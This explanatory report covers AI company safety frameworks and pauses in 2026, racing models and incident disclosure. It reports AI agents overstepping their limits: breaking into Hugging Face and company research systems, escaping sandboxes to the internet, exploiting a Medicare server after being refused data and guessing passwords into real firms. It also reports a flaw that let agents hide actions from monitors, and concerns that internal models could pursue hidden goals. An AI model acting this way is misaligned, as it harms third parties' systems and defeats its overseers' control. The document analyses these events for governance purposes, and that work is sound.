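The most demanding promise in a company's safety framework is to stop work on a model it can't make safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its version of that promise. But by the end of September both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their most advanced training, and OpenAI had shelved a planned release.

### How a framework should bind a company

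A safety framework starts from a capability threshold, which describes something dangerous a model might be able to do. The company tests its models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company has to put certain safeguards in place, or stop development if it can't. METR lists conditions for halting development as a common element of company policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this scheme to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, since it could do serious damage from inside the company's network. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards that level requires.

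OpenAI controls every part of this process. Its staff choose and run the tests, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, and the company's leaders decide, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI also writes the standard for ending a halt. The framework therefore depends on employees being able to give leaders unwelcome results. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

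### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help.
- It can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had treated some models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, but none as Critical. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

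OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests writing attacks on known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws, all in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

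Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It found a way for a web page to break out of the browser and run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra Critical. The Critical threshold refers to "many" systems, but the company's published examples are only one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI seems to have interpreted its own rule cautiously.

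The framework then required safeguards against malicious users and against Astra acting without permission. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of these tests and Astra in none. Automated monitors read Astra's reasoning and can stop a task.

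OpenAI designed these tests itself. About one in 12 tricks still got past the model's own refusals, so the company relied on separate filters to catch them. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, but it sets no numerical threshold for this.

AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards might also block legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI accepted this inconvenience to paying customers, so its framework did affect the product.

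The framework had less effect on development. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. By then it had written new security requirements, so the instruction to halt until such requirements existed no longer applied.

### Why it is hard to pause alone

A simple game shows why a company might break a promise to pause even if it would like everyone to keep it. Two equally strong companies each decide whether to pause or continue, and each cares only about its own payoff.

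| | Company B pauses | Company B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Company A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B pauses, company A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore gets one point more by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both companies continue and get 1 each, although they would both have preferred that both pause and get 3 each.

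A penalty for continuing can change this. The expected penalty is the penalty's size multiplied by the chance that someone detects the violation, and pausing becomes the better choice only if the result is more than 1. The penalty therefore has to be larger than 2 if outsiders detect half of all violations, and larger than 10 if they detect one in 10. In practice it is mostly embarrassment, because safety frameworks carry no fines of their own.

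Companies can also punish each other if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose two companies each pause as long as the other does, but both resume development permanently after one violation. A company that breaks the agreement gains one point now and loses two in every later round. Each company therefore does better by keeping the agreement if it values each round at more than a third of the one before. But this works only if each company can see what the other is doing. It also fails if a company thinks one successful training run would put it permanently ahead, because it would then expect no losses in later rounds.

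The payoffs are invented, and real companies also care about things other than winning. The game is still useful for identifying what would have to change for a promise to hold. A company will pause by itself if continuing would hurt it enough, whatever its rivals do.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in their policies

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic wrote that this system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

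Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February 2026, removed that promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for the company's safety work, and on Risk Reports, which outside reviewers may examine. Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable after more than two years of experience with the policy.

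Anthropic argues against pausing alone. In a passage of its policy quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, it says that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe".

In the game, a company that pauses alone hurts itself, whereas Anthropic claims that pausing alone would hurt everyone. That could be true if the company's safety research depends on having leading models, or if its customers would move to a more careless developer. But any company can make the same argument, including the careless ones. The argument also depends on rivals progressing just as fast without the company that paused. Developers who learn from a leader's models through distillation would probably slow down if the leader stopped releasing new ones.

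Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments the company finds reasonable, though he credits it for admitting this. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers argued about whether the old promise had ever been unconditional. One wrote that the policy had clearly been presented as unconditional.

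From October 2024, the earlier policy let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. The 2026 version extended that idea but also removed the default of pausing, so Anthropic has much less to explain if it continues than it would have had under the old policy.

Anthropic updated the policy again in April 2026. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers. These changes concern reporting and do not restore the promise to pause.

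OpenAI had added its own clause about rivals in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it says that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to:

- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- say publicly that it was making an adjustment;
- find that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm; and
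- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

The duty to announce the change is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders can check it. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because it becomes easier to meet when other companies behave badly. Once a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards, a second such model adds less risk than the first did. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could also be more protective than the rival while doing very little.

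### The pauses of 2026

If competition always won, neither company would have stopped anything that year. Both did, several times.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber results | Some training of the latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | Probably break-ins by its models during tests | External cyber tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks |
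| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, autumn | A model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | At least seven weeks |

OpenAI's summer pause followed a July attack in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems. OpenAI then allowed some work to resume under tighter restrictions.

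OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and often gives it tools to work with. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI said the pause did not cover all research, all training or the products customers used.

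OpenAI spent the time isolating its training systems from the internet and extending its monitoring. It had previously focused monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If the monitoring system flags a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

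Running these monitors takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models they monitor. Unlike the two-week delay, this extra computing continues for as long as OpenAI keeps the safeguard.

On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pause in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using some of its higher-risk training environments, although it no longer had a general promise to pause. A month before the post, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

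OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, which they did in several ways. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

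OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. Three weeks later, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reported that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The public evidence that OpenAI was ready to resume therefore comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

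OpenAI also kept new models from customers. On 1 September it wrote that it had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release over the summer while it strengthened the safeguards. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

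By then OpenAI had also changed how it decides such cases. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access and has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

### Whether the policies caused the pauses

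In a September statement, OpenAI said that it would slow or stop development whenever it found an unacceptable safety risk. It presented the summer pause, which followed the Hugging Face incident, as an example of keeping that commitment.

The framework's influence is clearest in the restrictions on Astra. OpenAI imposed them within a day of concluding that the model might be Critical, and required additional monitoring because of that conclusion. Without a written threshold, the company might have used the same results to advertise the model.

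The other decisions are harder to attribute to the framework. OpenAI shut down its training service more than two weeks before it issued any warning about Astra, because agents had already broken into its systems. The September pause followed another escape. Anthropic's pause is even harder to attribute to a policy, since the company had removed its general promise to pause six months earlier. Incidents seem to have been enough to make both companies stop some of their work, whether or not a policy required it.

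OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company was also rewriting its framework because models were approaching thresholds that it had mostly written in 2023. Rewriting safety rules as models approach their thresholds may improve the rules, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company kept the old ones.

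Legal risk probably mattered too, although neither company has named it as a reason. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them could sue. Laws that refer to safety frameworks add to the risk. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets its obligations under California law and the European Union's code of practice. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider internal practices, including those the law doesn't require. Separating the documents may make it harder to hold OpenAI legally to the Preparedness Framework.

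Bad publicity can't fully explain why OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* places the pause amid reports that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks on US government websites. But the pause lasted 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, so it began several days before those reports. OpenAI may have expected the stories, and they gave it a reason not to resume too quickly.

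These pauses fit the game once its payoffs include the harm incidents do to the company. A company whose agents keep breaking out risks damage to its own systems, loss of customers' trust and expensive lawsuits. If it expects to lose more than one point this way by continuing, pausing is in its own interest even if its rival carries on. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was a larger sacrifice for OpenAI, but customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and the company could still sell them GPT-6 Astra.

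The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, while Chinese models trailed American ones by four to eight months. American rivals were closer, so the delay may have hurt OpenAI's position against them more. The companies have shown that they will stop for a few weeks to deal with a danger that threatens them directly, but they have not yet had to decide whether to stop for a year because of a danger that falls mostly on other people.

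### Calls to slow down together

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators. This matches the reasoning behind its February policy, since a company can admit evaluators without falling behind its competitors but falls behind if it slows down alone.

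Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Neither reply committed a company to training more slowly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's alignment blog.

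According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied three days after Amodei's essay that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. His example suggests that a company can delay a single product by itself, but it doesn't address Amodei's concern that the whole industry may be moving too fast for any one company to slow it.

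Amodei and Altman also have an interest in this argument. If only a joint slowdown can work, neither has to explain why his own company keeps going, and a joint slowdown would protect the leading companies' position. The argument may still be right, and the game supports it. But the companies could have made it more convincing by stating in advance how long they would pause if specified rivals did the same. A company that makes such a promise gives up nothing unless the others accept.

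An agreement to pause would need a way to avoid breaching antitrust law. It would also have to include Chinese developers or let them catch up. And the companies would have to know whether their rivals were complying. Outside evaluators could help check this at companies that admit them. Satellite images don't reveal what a data centre is being used to train, so a developer that doesn't admit evaluators could continue for months before anyone else found out.

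## What AI companies keep secret and what follows from it

An outsider would need to see a developer's training runs to check that it had paused, and companies don't publish those. They also withhold most details of their training data, computing power and chips, and of the models that only their staff can use. Their published test results are incomplete, and some incidents caused by their models stay private for months.

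### How much companies disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured this secrecy since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its later use. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much compute the final training run used, and another is whether it discloses the total including experiments.

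The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. But Wan and colleagues had rewritten many indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the averages are not directly comparable. Much of the rise in 2024 also came from a new method that let companies submit reports containing information they had never published. For 2025, six companies, including Anthropic, submitted no report, and the researchers searched for the information themselves.

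Some of the decline reflects a real drop in disclosure. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and what effect that use has. They disclosed more about tests, but usually not enough for anyone to repeat them. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

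IBM came first with 95 points, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. IBM also signed the Seoul commitments, but METR counted no safety framework from it, so a company can describe its model thoroughly without saying what risk would make it stop.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about the rest. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose weights anyone could download, averaged only 30 points.

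### Which chips trained which model

To judge export controls, analysts want to know whether Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of which chips were used to train the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Their software searched each model's description, its code and any linked paper, and found no sign of the chips for more than 40 percent of the models.

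This method probably overstates how much developers choose to disclose, because it counts code written for Nvidia's CUDA software as a strong sign of Nvidia chips even if the developer never says which chips it used. But the software used to find disclosures may have missed some. Most of the 4,000 models are also far from the frontier.

Closed models are no better documented. Epoch AI lists training hardware for only 38 percent of the closed models in its database of notable models, and not all of that information comes from the developers. According to news reports, DeepSeek has trained on Huawei chips, but its technical reports don't mention it. The method Unemployment Labs tested can sometimes identify the type of chip that generated a model's initial weights, but it doesn't work if the company keeps the weights private.

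### Claims that outsiders can't check

A published test score can mislead if the model saw the questions in training. A model that can solve 60 percent of new questions will score 72 percent on a test if 30 percent of the questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't correct for this.

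Safety results are also hard for outsiders to judge when the tests are secret. OpenAI published how often GPT-6 Astra resisted tricks meant to get its help with cyberattacks, but without seeing the tricks, outsiders can't tell whether they were as inventive as a real attacker's.

Even with the weights, researchers may not be able to reproduce a result. Epoch AI tested the scientific knowledge of GLM-4.6, an open-weight Chinese model, through several companies that host it. Its score ranged from about zero to 85 percent, depending on the host. The lowest score probably reflects a faulty set-up. But Ríos and colleagues cite a study that found differences of up to 9 percent in accuracy, partly because of hardware. Chips round numbers, and the order in which they add them changes the rounding. Small differences can build up over a long answer.

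Secrecy about compute also weakens research on export controls. Epoch's comparison of Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5, for example, relies on a speculative figure for GPT-5's training compute. If OpenAI published the actual figure, analysts could estimate more confidently how much of the Chinese lag comes from a shortage of chips.

### How late governments and the public learn of incidents

Two incidents in 2026 show where the delays arise. In one, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In the other, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a security test.

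| | OpenAI and Medicare | Google and three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June (18 June in the US) | May |
| Discovery | By 12 August | Late July, when the testing firm told Google |
| Report to an authority | 10 September | Google gives no date |
| Publication | 24 September | 18 September |

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. After the site refused it some data, the agent found a way to make the server carry out its instructions. It read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

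The public learned of the breach after 97 days. OpenAI took the first 54 to notice it, during a review of billions of test and training runs. That delay was a failure of monitoring, since OpenAI couldn't report a breach it hadn't noticed. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the Australian government, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

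OpenAI then emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the responsible agency, opened the message almost 36 hours later. The agency took the site offline on 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach. Until then, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

The government was responsible for most of the last 14 days of delay. The prime minister's office heard nothing for nine of those days, and Information Age reports that a Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach from New York, and Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) covered it on 24 September.

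Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI might have moved faster if the agent had taken patients' records. But the company spent four weeks establishing facts about a flaw in someone else's server, which the server's owner was better placed to do.

Google's case involved Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests the security of AI models. Irregular had built a test environment with fictional companies that was meant to be closed, but accidentally left it connected to the internet. One fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Gemini guessed a password to the real company's service. In two other tests, Gemini found login details in public code repositories. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, citing The Guardian, says Irregular informed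 Google after discovering that an OpenAI model had entered Hugging Face's systems.

Google said nothing publicly about the intrusions for about seven weeks. It confirmed them on 18 September after the Wall Street Journal reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. A spokesperson said Google had notified authorities, and an executive quoted in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* said Google had made sure the three companies knew.

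Google said it kept silent because its safety measures had worked. In ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), the company says that Gemini stopped by itself in each case before doing further damage. That may be true, but Google has an interest in saying so, and outsiders would need the test records to check it.

This is also a poor reason for staying silent, since other developers could have learned from the incident precisely because it did little harm. Irregular's faulty set-up had also affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which had disclosed their cases. Until 18 September, anyone who compared public incidents would have concluded that Google's models were better contained. Every company has a reason to stay silent if reporting incidents honestly makes it look worse than rivals that don't report theirs.

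### Models that only the company uses

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues work at or with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Their 2025 paper, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI's staff, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. OpenAI also finished Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice, in late 2022 but did not tell the public about it until 2024.

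Companies' internal use of models before release is the largest gap in what outsiders know, because it hides the most capable models when developers understand them least. A public release produces evidence whether or not the company wants it, because customers complain, researchers run their own tests, and hackers look for ways around the safeguards. None of this happens with a model that only employees can use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that most legal duties also begin at external release, so governments learn little about models before then.

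An internal model may also be more dangerous than the version on sale. Employees sometimes use "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Developers may give an internal model access to their code, their computing clusters and the tools they use to monitor it. Stix and colleagues worry most about companies that use such a model to build its successor. If the model pursued goals of its own and hid them, it could pass them on to later models before anyone outside the company knew the model existed.

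Stix and colleagues admit that much of this was speculative in 2025, when there was almost no public evidence of how companies used their internal models. Incidents in 2026 provided some evidence. The Medicare agent was an internal model that lacked ordinary safeguards, and OpenAI shut down a training service in July after agents had compromised its research systems. These cases confirm that internal models can cause harm outside and inside a company, but not the worst scenario, in which a model secretly corrupts its successor.

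A company may also keep a model internal for a long time out of caution. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and testing a model on a few employees is less risky than testing it on millions of customers. Outsiders need to know that the model exists and what it is allowed to do, but they don't need access to it.

Companies may have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, and a model that does the work of scarce AI researchers may be worth more inside the company than on the market. Withholding models would make comparisons between countries less reliable. If an American developer used a model for six months before releasing it, and a Chinese model matched it six months after its release, published comparisons would show a lag of six months, while the real lag would be up to a year.

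### Non-disclosure agreements and whistleblowers

Outsiders can't see internal models, so they depend on employees to report problems. A whistleblower revealed that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o. But employees usually sign non-disclosure agreements, and some companies have imposed further restrictions.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which was often worth more than the rest of their savings. The agreement also barred them from saying it existed, which helps explain why outsiders had not heard of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and gave up the right to his equity. After the report, OpenAI said it would not enforce the clauses and released most former employees from them.

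In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, while many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal. An engineer who thought a model was unsafe might therefore have had no protected way to say so, even to a regulator.

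The California law of September 2025 that requires safety frameworks partly fixes this. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law, but only if their job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An engineer on a product team who happened to see an agent's logs might not qualify.

Companies can also set their own whistleblowing rules. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and had done so after the scandal over its exit agreements. Formal protection doesn't prevent other consequences of speaking out, such as a damaged career in a small industry. Employees may also misjudge risks or leak secrets that deserve protection, so a confidential channel to a regulator is safer than a leak to the press.

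### Good reasons for secrecy

Some secrets protect the public. Publishing details of how a company guards its model weights would help thieves, and publishing a list of successful jailbreaks would help people misuse the model. Security researchers normally tell the owner of a flawed system first and publish the flaw after it is fixed. By that standard, OpenAI was right not to announce the Medicare flaw in August, but it should have told Services Australia immediately.

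Companies also hide the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because rivals can use it for distillation. Wan and colleagues award a point for showing users this reasoning and another for releasing the weights. A frontier developer that scored 100 would have released things it may have good reason to protect, so a higher score isn't always better.

Protecting trade secrets is also a reasonable concern, because a company will spend less on finding better training methods if competitors can copy them for free. But this is a reason to keep the methods secret, not the fact that a model broke into a hospital or a government website.

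Other reasons for secrecy serve only the company's interests. Developers that describe their training data risk lawsuits from the people who made it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In these lawsuits, a court may need the information that the company most wants to withhold.

### Whether rivals should know how strong they are

Secrecy can make rivals misjudge one another. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and pressed for a faster build-up. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown the Soviets had only a few. Kimi K3 caused a smaller surprise in 2026, unsettling Americans who had counted on a longer lead.

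Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013, that it can be dangerous for companies to tell one another what their models can do. In their model, each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins the race. The winner's AI then avoids disaster with probability *s*.

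A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Its expected payoff is then just under *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The follower stays behind if the second amount is at least as large, which means that the leader can afford a safety level of

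*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With *e* = 1, a leader ahead by 0.8 runs a 20 percent risk of disaster. If the lead is only 0.1, the risk is 90 percent, because teams that know they are close cut safety almost to nothing.

The table applies the model's solutions to two teams and averages the risk over all possible capabilities.

| What each team knows | Risk with *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | Risk with *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 |
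|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that information increases the danger. In the table, the danger always rises at the first step, when teams learn their own strength. But real companies already know a good deal about their own models, so a debate about disclosure concerns the second step, when teams learn about their rival. That step can raise or lower the risk: it adds nine percentage points in the first example and subtracts 14 in the second.

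Information about a rival reassures a leader who learns that the follower is far behind, but it alarms teams that learn they are close. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied both effects in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They allowed for luck, so a small lead makes victory more likely but does not guarantee it. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive, and that the reassurance often outweighs the alarm.

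These models can't settle what AI companies should publish, because nobody knows the real values of *μ* and *e*. They also assume that one team wins once and for all. But they give a reason for caution about full disclosure among the leading American developers, because it would mostly show them that they are close together.

### Openness about safeguards

In both models, teams choose their safety levels without seeing each other's choices. If a company could see its rivals' safeguards, it could promise to match them. A promise to pause together also requires that visibility. Disclosing safeguards therefore makes restraint easier, even where disclosing capabilities would speed up the race.

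It is hard for a company to explain its safety measures without also revealing what its models can do. When OpenAI announced stricter controls because GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level, it also told rivals how good Astra was at hacking. Stix and colleagues suggest avoiding this by giving information about internal models to selected recipients, such as government agencies, instead of publishing it.

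A company can reveal a good deal about its safeguards without helping attackers or rivals. It can say which controls it uses, who tested them and how often they failed, while keeping the details of the attacks private. For example, OpenAI published Astra's refusal rate, which showed how often the tricks worked, without identifying the successful ones. Companies can do the same with incident reports. A rival learns very little about how to build a better model from the fact that Gemini guessed a password, but other developers who learned of it could have been prompted to check whether their test environments were connected to the internet.

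## Laws that require disclosure

Companies could publish more about their safeguards and incidents without helping their rivals, but many choose not to, so California, New York and the European Union have made some disclosures mandatory. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect a year later. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026.

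### How disclosure changes conduct

A disclosure law changes what a company does only if the company produces the information, someone who can act on it reads it, and the company expects a consequence. Suppose developers had to publish how often their agents escape from test environments. Customers might ignore the figure, but if insurers raised premiums because of it, developers would have a reason to build better test environments, even though no law required them to.

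The best-known measured case is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles. County inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners seldom saw the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. From January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card with a letter grade, and most cities in the county soon made restaurants display it in the window. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, published in 2003, reported three results:

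- Inspection scores rose by about 5 percent.
- Restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more than those with a B. Before the cards, revenue had not depended on hygiene scores at all.
- Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent.

The last result mattered most because scores can rise when kitchens get cleaner or when inspectors become more generous. Either could explain the increase that Transparency Policy Project reports in the share of restaurants with an A, from 58 percent at the start to 83 percent by 2003.

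Jin and Leslie estimated the effect on illness by comparing the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California. They also compared it with the change in digestive illnesses that don't come from food, in case hospital admissions in Los Angeles were changing for other reasons.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found a different explanation. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced the cards in 1998. Admissions there had peaked in 1994 and were already falling. When Ho and his colleagues applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect, but it disappeared when they corrected the statistical model.

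Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles still fell compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant, and suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. That is possible, but the end of the outbreak explains both the same pattern and why the decline began before the cards were introduced.

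Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue. The Los Angeles case is therefore fairly good evidence that disclosure can influence customers and raise measured quality, but poor evidence that it prevents harm.

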